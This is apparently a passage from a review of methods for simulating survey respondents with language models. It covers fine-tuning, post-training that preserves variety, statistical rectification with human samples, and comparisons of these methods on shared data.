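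A simpler idea is to give the model extra reward for unlikely answers. In a small artificial task, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that this made a model's choices considerably more varied. For a survey, it would be little better than adding noise, because the extra reward depends on how rare an answer is for the model, regardless of how rare it is among people.

### One model for each person

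Converging on a single answer does less harm when a model represents only one person. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each of 21 American voters, 18 Swiss candidates and six German parties. The prompt named only the country, so no demographic label could trigger a stereotype. Each model learned from the answers of the voter, candidate or party it represented, with 67 answers for each American voter. Training used GRPO with a reward for exact matches, with or without a supervised stage first.

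They scored the models by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every answer option equal weight. The largest model, Magistral 24B, scored 71% for the Swiss candidates, whose questions had two options (random guessing would score 50%), and 45% for the American voters, whose questions had three (random guessing would score 33%). Combining supervised training with reinforcement learning gave the best results in eight of nine comparisons. A preference method related to DPO often did worse than guessing.

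Even these models lost some of the differences between people. The simulated Swiss candidates were more centrist and more conservative than the real ones. The method also needs dozens of answers from each person, and Berdoz and colleagues say that training enough models for a representative sample would currently cost too much.

### Post-training that keeps variety

All these methods usually start from a post-trained model, so it would help if post-training preserved more variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured the variety of stories written by the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. In their own training runs, more instruction examples reduced variety further. They conclude that models learn the narrow range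 of topics in the instruction data along with the ability to follow instructions.

Their remedy, *annotation-anchored training*, separates choosing what to write about from writing it. During the original training on ordinary text, each document begins with a short description of its content, such as "TOPIC: family relationships". The post-training examples also have descriptions, but the loss excludes them. The model therefore learns to write a good reply for a given description, while the mix of descriptions it generates stays largely the same. The finished model first generates a description and then a reply to match.

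With this method, a 2.5-billion-parameter model recovered about 85% of the story variety that standard instruction tuning had removed. On three sets of open-ended prompts, it also kept more variety than standard training did. Only a developer who controls the original training can use the method, so it doesn't help a researcher working with an existing model.

Springer and colleagues did not test personas or surveys. They preserve the variety of the training text, which may not match the variety of opinion in a group. A model prompted with "a Hispanic woman" would also still pick a topic based on what that text associates with Hispanic women, so its answers could become more varied without becoming less stereotyped.

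## Correcting the results after simulation

A fine-tuned model can still be wrong, and many researchers can't train the model they use. In either case, researchers can leave the simulated answers as they are and correct the totals and averages afterwards. Most ways of doing this need some answers from real people to measure how far off the simulation is.

### Subtracting the simulator's error

*Rectification* uses a small human sample to correct an estimate from many simulated answers. The best-known version is *prediction-powered inference*. A researcher asks a few people the survey question and has the model simulate each of them, which reveals the model's average error. The model also simulates a much larger number of people whose traits are known, for example from census records, but whom nobody has asked. The estimate is:

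estimate = w × S + (H − w × S₀)

Here H is the average human answer, S₀ is the average simulated answer for the same people, and S is the average simulated answer for everyone else. The weight w, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much the simulation counts.

Suppose 50 people's answers average 2.0, the simulations of those people average 2.6, and the other simulations average 2.5. With a weight of 1, the researcher subtracts the full error of 0.6 from 2.5 and gets 1.9. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 2.5 + (2.0 − 0.5 × 2.6) = 1.95. With a weight of 0, the estimate is the human average, 2.0.

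The same formula can be written as H + w × (S − S₀). If the model's answers are 0.6 too high for everyone, that error is in both S and S₀ and cancels out. The remaining difference of −0.1 suggests that the 50 people happen to have traits that go with slightly higher answers than the population average, and the formula adjusts for this. So the simulation only corrects for chance differences between the sample and the population, while the level of the estimate comes from the human answers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same logic under the name of the difference estimator.

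A researcher can correct a whole distribution by applying the formula to the share of people who chose each answer. The human answers must not come from the model's training data, because the model's error on those answers would understate its error on new ones.

### How the weight limits the harm

A poor simulator can make the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. The variance of the estimate is:

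variance = w² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − w × simulated) / n

Here n is the number of people in the human sample and N is the number of other simulated people. When N is very large, only the second part matters. The best weight is then the correlation between simulated and human answers, times the ratio of the human standard deviation to the simulated one.

In Suchecki and Florès's study, the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.28. If human and simulated answers had the same spread, a weight of 1 would raise the variance by 44% (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.28 = 1.44), so the estimate from 100 people would be only as precise as the human average from 69. The best weight, 0.28, would lower the variance by 8%, equivalent to having 8.5% more people. The ordinary regression in the same study had a correlation of 0.44, which would be equivalent to having 24% more people. If the simulated answers were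 unrelated to the human ones, the best weight would be 0, leaving just the human average.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced a way to choose this weight from the data. It proves that, for large samples, the result is essentially never worse than using the human answers alone. In a small sample, the estimate of the weight is uncertain.

Variety matters much less here than in other uses of simulated answers. A simulator whose answers vary too little can still be useful, because giving them a larger weight makes up for the small spread. Adding random variation only lowers the correlation, so it makes the correction less precise.

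In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of weight with four small models from 2024. They used 100 human answers to each of three questions: how many calories people eat in a day, whether they live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major decisions. A fixed weight of 1 reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average, depending on the simulation method. A weight chosen from the data increased it by 1% to 7%.

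The errors in the estimates fell much more, from averages of 35–86% without correction to 3–5% with the chosen weight. But that weight averaged only 0.15 for the question about calories, 0.3 for the one about parents and 0.05 for the one about the Supreme Court. At 0.05, the estimate is practically the human average. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking 100 people, which the researcher could have done without a simulation.

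Wei and Zhu's test is larger and uses newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They estimated the averages of 37 opinion measures from the General Social Survey and 46 health measures from another national survey, using census data on over three million people. The best language model increased the effective sample size by an average of 2.8% for opinions and 2.6% for health. For a survey of 3,544 people, a 2.8% increase is equivalent to about 100 extra interviews. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys did better, with gains of 7.5% for opinions and 12.2% for health. The gains were usually smaller for estimates of differences between demographic groups than for estimates of averages.

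A language model can still be useful for a new question that has no earlier answers to train on. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. The statistical model needed about 1,000 training answers to do as well.

None of these corrections works if the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways the researcher can't observe. Suppose people who distrust institutions tend to refuse a survey about trust. The human average is then too high, and rectification moves the simulated results toward that wrong average. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) tested a more elaborate correction that also models who responds, on artificial data with a known right answer. When the decision to respond depended on the answer, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so in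 at most 0.2% of runs.

### Why small groups remain uncertain

The number of people sampled from each group limits the precision of that group's estimate. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for an average is about ±0.20 with 100 people and ±0.62 with ten. At a correlation of 0.28, rectification would reduce ±0.62 only to about ±0.60. Even that is optimistic, because ten people are too few to choose the weight reliably. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections become unstable in very small groups.

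Measuring the average error on the whole sample and subtracting it from every group's answers avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the simulated answers are 0.7 too high for a majority that makes up 90% of the population, and 0.3 too low for the other 10%. The average error is 0.6. Subtracting it from everyone leaves the majority's answers only 0.1 too high, but the minority's are now 0.9 too low. The difference between the groups is still off by 1.0, so this correction can't remove an exaggerated group difference.

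When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to simulated calorie intakes, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Errors fell for five other groups, defined by race or income. A researcher who needs an accurate estimate for a small group therefore has to recruit more of its members.

### Learning a correction for answer shares

A researcher can learn a general correction from questions that people have already answered, instead of measuring the error on the question of interest. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) does this with three surveys, on science and health, American opinion, and values around the world. Without training the language model further, the researchers use the human answers to fit a regression that predicts the share of people who choose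 an answer from the share the model gives it. They then apply the regression to questions it has not seen and rescale the predicted shares to add up to 100%.

For example, suppose a model gives four answers shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while the human shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. A regression trained on other questions might multiply each share by 0.4 and add 15 percentage points, giving 39%, 23%, 23% and 15%. These shares are closer to the human ones, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.27 instead of 0.55. But the researcher would get the same shares by replacing 60% of the model's answers with answers picked uniformly at random. The regression's only input is the model's share, so it gives the two answers at 20% the same corrected share, although people chose one five times as often as the other.

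Kambhatla and colleagues score the match by dividing the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from one, so 100% is a perfect match. The correction raised this score by an average of 16.3 points across 15 models. The table shows the results by group when five models from 2024 output their answer shares directly.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7% | 81.1% |
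| South America | 73.3% | 83.9% |
| Western Africa | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| Northern America | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Northern Europe | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Very conservative Americans | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| Moderate Americans | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| Very liberal Americans | 80.7% | 83.7% |
| Low income | 76.6% | 83.1% |
| Middle income | 74.6% | 81.0% |
| High income | 76.2% | 83.3% |

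The groups that started with the worst match gained most. Much of this pattern comes from one weak model, OLMo 2 7B, whose score for Central Africa rose from 38% to 79%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 85.5% to 87.7%. The prompts behind these figures named no group, so each model gave one set of shares per question, which the researchers compared with every group's answers. The correction therefore moved a single distribution closer to Central Africans' answers and further from Australians', without helping the models distinguish the two groups. When prompts named a group, the average score for stated shares rose by a similar amount, from 81.1% to 86.2%.

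On the values survey, the correction may have discarded the models' answers entirely. With prompts that named no group, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3% after correction, although their original scores ranged from 46.5% to 75.3%. The most likely explanation is that the regression predicted the same share for every answer regardless of the model's output, which after rescaling is equivalent to random guessing. On the other two surveys, the corrected scores differ more between models, so the correction probably kept some of the models' information.

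Kambhatla and colleagues found that between one and ten human distributions were usually enough to train the regression. Needing so little human data is an advantage, but it is also consistent with the regression mostly learning to spread the answers out. They suggest that a separate correction for each group would work better, but they did not test this.

### Turning free text into scale answers

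When asked for a rating, models often give the same number repeatedly, but their answers in words are more nuanced. *Semantic similarity rating* therefore derives ratings from written answers. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) asked simulated consumers to say in a sentence or two how likely they were to buy a product. The researchers wrote a reference statement for each point on a five-point scale. A program then computed the embedding of each reply and its cosine similarity to each statement, subtracted the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, and rescaled them to add up to 1.

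If a reply has similarities of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45 to the five statements, subtracting 0.30 leaves 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The reply then counts as 10% of a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of statements.

The researchers compared the simulations with 57 real surveys about personal care products, which had 9,300 participants in total. They measured similarity as one minus the largest gap between the simulated and human cumulative shares. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave a number directly, it usually answered 3, and the similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.88 for the new method. The new method also improved the ranking of products, raising the correlation between simulated and human averages from about 80% to 90% of the correlation between two halves of the human sample.

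The method improves the ranking, but the better distribution is weaker evidence that it simulates consumers well. A thousand copies of the same reply would still produce the spread in the example above, because the spread comes from the imprecise match between a sentence and a number, not from differences between consumers. Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the statements may work less well on others.

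In one of their experiments, the researchers removed all demographic details from the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The similarity between the simulated and human rating distributions rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but the correlation with the human product averages fell from 92% to 50% of the human benchmark. The overall mix of ratings was more realistic, but the ratings were much less useful for predicting which products people preferred.

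The results for groups were mixed. GPT-4o reproduced the lower interest of the youngest and oldest consumers, and both models reproduced the effect of money problems, although GPT-4o exaggerated it for one description of those problems. Neither model consistently reproduced patterns by gender, region or ethnicity, and Maier and colleagues advise caution with any analysis of subgroups. The method also doesn't change the text of the replies, so if a reply is a caricature, the rating is based on that caricature.

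### Mixing in answers from a second model

The simplest correction is *prior mixing*, in which a second model answers a small, random share of the queries. It needs no human answers once the researcher has set it up. Ziaei had Qwen 3.5 9B, which had no survey training, answer 5% of the queries in place of the fine-tuned Tulu 3 70B. The dispersion ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. The gain in spread was similar when Ziaei repeated the random split ten times.

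The countries that had lost most of their variety stayed far from the human level. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36 and Ethiopia's from 0.18 to 0.26, while Australia's rose from 0.81 to 0.90. Sending more queries to the second model did not solve the problem. In a preliminary test, splitting the queries evenly between the models produced an almost perfect ratio of 0.98 but increased the distance from 0.60 to 0.70.

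Ziaei did not test whether random answers would have worked as well, but the published figures allow a rough check for the question about wife-beating. The fine-tuned model always answered 1, while Nigerians' answers had an average of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 1.99. Replacing 5% of the model's answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 10 would give the model's answers a standard deviation of 1.17. This would raise Nigeria's dispersion ratio on this question from 0 to 0.59 and reduce the distance from 1.23 to about 1.0. Averaged over the six questions, the increase in the ratio would account for 0.10 of Nigeria's 0.23 gain.

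Noise could therefore explain much, or perhaps all, of the improvement. The second model was still more accurate than random guessing, with 39% of its answers correct, compared with about 20% for random guesses on these scales. It is unknown whether the variety it added resembles that of real Nigerians.

### When a corrected total is enough

None of these methods changes the simulated responses. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that the responses stay biased after rectification, which matters if a researcher wants to ask follow-up questions or use the same answers to estimate something else.

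A corrected total is enough for a researcher who has a good human sample and needs only an overall figure, such as the share of a population that supports a policy. Semantic similarity rating may be enough to choose which product ideas to test on real people, at least for familiar kinds of products. Rectification can estimate differences between groups only with a sufficient human sample from each group, and the other methods offer little assurance that such estimates are accurate.

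Correcting aggregate estimates doesn't change the individual replies, so it doesn't help anyone who reads them or uses them, for example in simulated interviews, simulated social networks or training data for another model. With enough human answers, a researcher could have corrected GPT-4's estimate of how people with impaired vision view immigration, but the simulated person's reply would still have attributed that view to being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

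## Direct comparisons of the methods on the same data

Most studies test one kind of method on their own survey with their own measure, so it is hard to tell from their results which works best. A few compare several methods on the same people and questions.

### Training the model or correcting its estimates

Before correcting any estimates, Krsteski and colleagues compared four ways of simulating answers. Two used only prompts: one listed a person's demographic traits, and the other added a persona that a second model had written from the person's earlier answers. The other two fine-tuned the model, either on answers from earlier rounds of the same survey or on SubPOP, a dataset of the share of each group that chose each answer in Pew surveys. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, a small Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024.

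The question about calories came from a national nutrition survey in which about 8,500 people listed everything they ate on two days. The other two questions, about living standards and the Supreme Court, came from Pew's panel and had fewer than 700 respondents each. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true average, as a percentage of that average. The last column gives the average error after rectification with 100 human answers.

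| | Calories | Living standards | Supreme Court | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 7.6% | 2.3% | 62.4% | – |
| Demographic prompt | 88.1% | 47.5% | 31.2% | 4.3% |
| Persona from earlier answers | 82.1% | 50.2% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier rounds | 7.0% | 34.3% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 180.8% | 44.8% | 33.1% | 3.5% |

All four uncorrected simulations had larger errors (35% to 86%) than the baseline without a model, which averaged 24%. The paper's summary mistakenly includes this baseline in its range for uncorrected simulation, 24% to 86%. For calories, the baseline reused what people had reported on the other day, and fine-tuning on those reports was hardly more accurate than copying them. On the two Pew questions, which were new, the same kind of fine-tuning had errors of 34% and 63%, and both prompts were more accurate than fine-tuning on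 the Supreme Court question.

The baseline for the Pew questions is harder to interpret. Krsteski and colleagues describe it as random answers, which would average 2.5 on the four-option Supreme Court question if each option were equally likely. The true average was 3.57, so the error should be about 30%, not 62%.

After correction, the four methods' results are so close that their ranking may be due to chance. If answers to the question about living standards have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the average answer from 100 people will typically be off by about 3% by chance.

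Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers about food between fine-tuning and correction, since no answer can serve both purposes. The error was lowest when 20% of the answers went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. Giving more to fine-tuning made the estimates more precise on average, but also less accurate and less predictable. They therefore recommend using most of the answers for correction, unless the goal is a simulator for follow-up questions, in which case they recommend using all the answers for fine-tuning.

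The tested splits used between 10% and 80% of the answers for fine-tuning, so they don't show whether using none would be better. If 200 of 1,000 answers are used for fine-tuning, the simulation has to increase the effective sample size of the 800 left for correction by 25% just to make up for the loss. The largest increase for any method was 14%, with 100 human answers, and the gains shrank as the human sample grew. A researcher who needs only an average would probably do better to estimate it from all 1,000 answers.

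### A pilot survey of 74 people

Choi and colleagues compared prompting, rectification and fine-tuning on a survey from May 2020, in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, 18 true and 18 false. All the methods that needed human answers used the same 5% pilot sample of 74 people, and the researchers simulated the other 1,392. Each simulated person had a profile with demographic traits, habits of thinking, news sources and feelings about the virus.

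Each person's *discernment* score was the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones. The prompts asked for all 36 ratings at once or one at a time, with or without the answers of five pilot participants as examples.

The fine-tuning used Qwen3 8B with *adapters*, small sets of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. One version wrote its answer as text, and the other used a *classification head*, a small network that turns the model's internal state into a probability for each answer option.

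In the table, "trait links" compares the correlations between discernment and 12 traits in the simulated data with those in the human data. A score of 1 means that every simulated correlation matches the human one in direction and size. "Distance" is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human discernment scores. The last two columns compare each simulated person with the corresponding real person.

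| | Trait links | Distance | Individual correlation | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Prompt with examples, all claims | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Prompt with examples, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, generated text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
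| Fine-tuned, classification head | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The classification head gave the best result on three of the four measures. The version that generated text, trained on the same pilot data with the same kind of adapters, was among the worst on most measures. It got the direction of the correlation right for only 6 of the 12 traits, no better than chance, possibly because 74 people's answers are enough to teach a model to choose among a few options but not to change how it writes. Choi and colleagues trained each version only once, so the difference could also be partly luck.

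Asking about one claim at a time, without any human answers, came close to the better version of fine-tuning. It scored 0.80 on trait links (95% interval 0.71 to 0.85), compared with 0.85 (0.76 to 0.89) for fine-tuning, and its individual error was slightly lower. Fine-tuning was clearly better only on the distribution of scores. The prompt with five examples and all the claims at once came closest on that measure, with slightly overlapping intervals, but it did poorly on trait links, so no single prompt matched the fine-tuned model on every measure.

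Both of the strongest methods exaggerated the influence of traits. The classification head produced correlations between traits and discernment that were on average 28% stronger than among real people, and the single-claim prompt produced correlations that were 48% stronger. The study did not include an ordinary regression baseline.

Rectification brought every prompt to nearly the same estimates. The actual averages were 2.04 for false claims and 3.13 for true claims. Without rectification, the weakest prompt gave 1.77 and 3.45, while the prompt that included examples and presented one claim at a time gave 2.02 and 3.13. With rectification, all four prompts gave 2.11 or 2.12 for false claims and between 3.07 and 3.09 for true claims. Rectification therefore made the worst simulation more accurate and the best one slightly less accurate. The rectified estimates are probably close to the averages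 of the 74 pilot participants.

### Who the best simulator fits least

Choi and colleagues then examined the classification-head model within groups. Its score for trait links was 0.85 overall, but 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69 and 0.40 for conservatives. The interval for conservatives runs from 0.00 to 0.65, so the model may have learned anything from nothing to a fair amount about how conservatives differ from one another. If the pilot had the same political mix as the other respondents, it included only about 11 conservatives.

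The distance from the human scores was 0.27 for conservatives, 0.22 for independents and 0.31 for liberals, all higher than the 0.17 for everyone together. Smaller samples raise these distances somewhat, but pooling the groups can also cancel out their errors. The individual correlation was also lower within each group, between 0.17 and 0.29 compared with 0.37 overall. Some of the model's apparent skill at predicting individuals may therefore come from predicting differences between political groups.

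All the intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test respondents. A different pilot sample or another training run could change the ranking, and the results come from one survey on one subject. Still, Ziaei's fine-tuned Tulu also had a good overall score that hid a failure in particular groups, since it lost almost all variety in some countries.

### How much of the gain is only a wider spread

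Fine-tuning often improves a simulation by making its answers more varied, which a higher temperature can also do. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, compared the two methods using Llama 3.2 1B, a small 2024 model, and about 1,500 Pew questions. The original model's answers had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22 from the American public's. The single temperature that worked best on the training questions lowered this distance to 0.17, and fine-tuning lowered it to 0.13 on new questions.

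More than half of the improvement from fine-tuning therefore did not require teaching the model anything about particular questions. The rest is better evidence of learning, because fine-tuning came close to the best result that adjusting the temperature could give. When Jo used the real answers to choose the best temperature for each question, the distance was 0.11, only slightly better than fine-tuning achieved without seeing those answers. The test had no personas, so it doesn't show whether the model learned anything about groups.

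*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a model with two fine-tuned versions of it on 22 questions and found that fine-tuning largely corrected the spread of answers but improved little else. The variance of the real answers averaged 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the original model and 0.09 for both fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning therefore raised the dispersion ratio from roughly 0.77 to 0.95. But the fine-tuned versions ranked the questions by average answer no better than the original, with rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.64 compared with 0.71. The simulated and real distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions for the original model, and on 21 and 22 for the fine-tuned versions.

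Fine-tuning can also make a country's simulated average more accurate without making the simulated differences between people in that country more accurate. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) divided World Values Survey respondents into more than 600 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. It then tested whether groups that differ a lot in the survey also differ a lot in the simulation. A score of 1 means the simulation correctly ranks all pairs of groups by how much they differ, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

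Across 164 combinations of model, question and method of collecting answers, the median score for ranking the groups was about 0.06. The models included Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.6 Terra, so the problem is not limited to old models. Even a perfect simulation would score below 1 on this ranking, because the human answers from small groups contain sampling noise. The simulated answers for a typical group were still fairly close to the human ones, with a median accuracy of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

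The researchers also fine-tuned six of the models on German or Mexican survey answers. Training on the Mexican answers moved the average for Mexico 0.038 closer to the survey on the same scale, but an overall score that includes the differences between groups fell by 0.010. This is unsurprising because the training answers were national totals, which contained no information about how Mexicans differ from one another.

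### Whether answers to different questions fit together

Williams and colleagues compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a model trained on Reddit posts with a separate adapter for each group, such as Germans, men or liberals. A closer match to the share of people choosing each answer did not bring a closer match to the correlations between answers to different questions.

OpinionGPT's answer shares were closer to the human ones than those from persona prompts for eight of the ten groups. But when the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, agreement with the human pattern of correlations was 0.24 for persona prompts and −0.02 for OpinionGPT. On the individual questions, OpinionGPT's correlations were slightly closer in size to the human ones, with a typical error of 0.64 compared with 0.68 for persona prompts. Neither method did well, since randomly shuffled human averages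 had an error of 0.85.

Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT lost the pattern because its separate adapters can diverge, whereas persona prompts all use the same model. They did not test this explanation. Their correlations also compare only ten group averages, and these averages can't show whether one simulated person's answers are consistent with each other.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, tested individual respondents, using models trained on surveys. One of their measures is *Cronbach's alpha*, which shows how consistently people answer related questions:

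alpha = r / (r − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

Here r is the number of questions. Suppose the answers to two questions each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the total score is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3.2) = 0.75. If a program draws the two answers independently, the variance of the total is 2 and alpha is 0, even when the share of each answer is exactly right for both questions.

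The table shows results for Qwen3.5 9B in familiar countries, on new questions from a European survey of values and an international survey of teachers. "Shares" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answer shares, and "consistency" is the average error in alpha.

| | Values: shares | Values: consistency | Teachers: shares | Teachers: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.075 | 0.51 | 0.061 | 0.81 |
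| Trained on single questions | 0.024 | 0.36 | 0.017 | 0.64 |
| Trained with earlier answers in view | 0.044 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| Combined method | 0.024 | 0.08 | 0.017 | 0.01 |

Training on single questions greatly improved the answer shares but left most of the inconsistency. Showing the model a respondent's earlier answers sharply improved consistency, but the answer shares were usually less accurate.

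The combined method uses two models. One predicts the share of each answer, and the other is trained on complete questionnaires and generates 16 candidate questionnaires for each respondent. A program then weights the candidates so that their answer shares match the first model's predictions, and draws questionnaires according to these weights.

In an invented example with two yes-or-no questions, 50% of the candidates answer yes to both, 30% answer no to both, and 10% give each of the mixed combinations. So 60% answer yes to each question, but the first model predicts 50%. Reweighting the candidates to match that prediction gives about 40% with two yeses, 40% with two noes and 10% with each mixed combination. People who say yes to one question still usually say yes to the other, whereas drawing the two answers separately would have given 25% for every combination.

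The combined method had the lowest consistency error in all 12 main tests. Even with only 1,000 training respondents, its error in alpha on the values survey was 0.07, compared with 0.41 for training on single questions. Consistency error also counts answers that are too consistent, as a caricature's would be if they all followed from one stereotype.

### From multiple-choice answers to written ones

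The main tests for caricature and misportrayal use written answers, but researchers usually test fine-tuning and correction on multiple-choice questions. The closest equivalent to caricature there is a trait having too much influence on the answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' answers. This kind of test could show whether fine-tuning makes a model rely less on a trait, but not whether the reasons a simulated person gives for an opinion are stereotyped.

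Better multiple-choice answers do not guarantee less stereotyped writing. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, using names in prompts removed many marked words from self-descriptions but did not make most models' survey answers more accurate. Training on survey data could do the reverse, correcting the answers but leaving the stereotypes in the text. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues for more open-ended questions in simulations, partly because fixed options push models towards views the researcher has already framed.

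No published study appears to have tested whether survey-trained models write less stereotyped text when they play members of a group. In the closest study, after the training on Pew questions, Jo had the original and fine-tuned models each write 100 replies to eight prompts, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare. The two sets did not noticeably differ. Jo considers this unsurprising, because the training changed only the probabilities of answer letters such as A and B. But the comparison was informal and used no personas or measure of stereotyping.

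Training a model on short answers can make its other writing worse. When Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it began to leave the punchlines off its jokes and cut about a third of its stories short. Krsteski and colleagues' calorie results may be another example. The version trained on SubPOP's multiple-choice questions had to write lists of foods, and its error was 181%, twice that of the model given only a demographic prompt. That error corresponds to an average of nearly 5,000 calories a day, compared with the true figure of 1,766.

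Survey training can also influence judgments outside surveys. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give low ratings to statements about one value, such as security, while keeping their ratings of other values the same. They then had the models judge who was at fault in personal conflicts described on Reddit. For most values, the judgments moved in the expected direction, but for conformity they moved slightly the other way in all three models. The researchers measured the probabilities of three fixed verdicts, so this test doesn't cover writing either.

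When studies score written answers, their measures may miss stereotypes. *Polypersona* (2025) fine-tuned small models to answer as personas and reports high scores on BERTScore, which compares a text's meaning with that of a reference text, but a reply can be close to the reference and still contain a stereotype. A single score also doesn't capture variety in writing. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The models' answers typically covered four themes and the human answers one, yet the models' answers were more similar to one another in meaning.

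OpinionGPT's training data may be better suited to reducing misportrayal, because the posts show how group members write when they speak for themselves. But Williams and colleagues tested only the model's multiple-choice answers. A direct test would have a model write as the same personas before and after training, then compare both sets of texts with what members and outsiders write. Researchers could also run CoMPosT on the two sets quickly. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with language models, includes a version of CoMPosT that took about 20 minutes with GPT-3.5.
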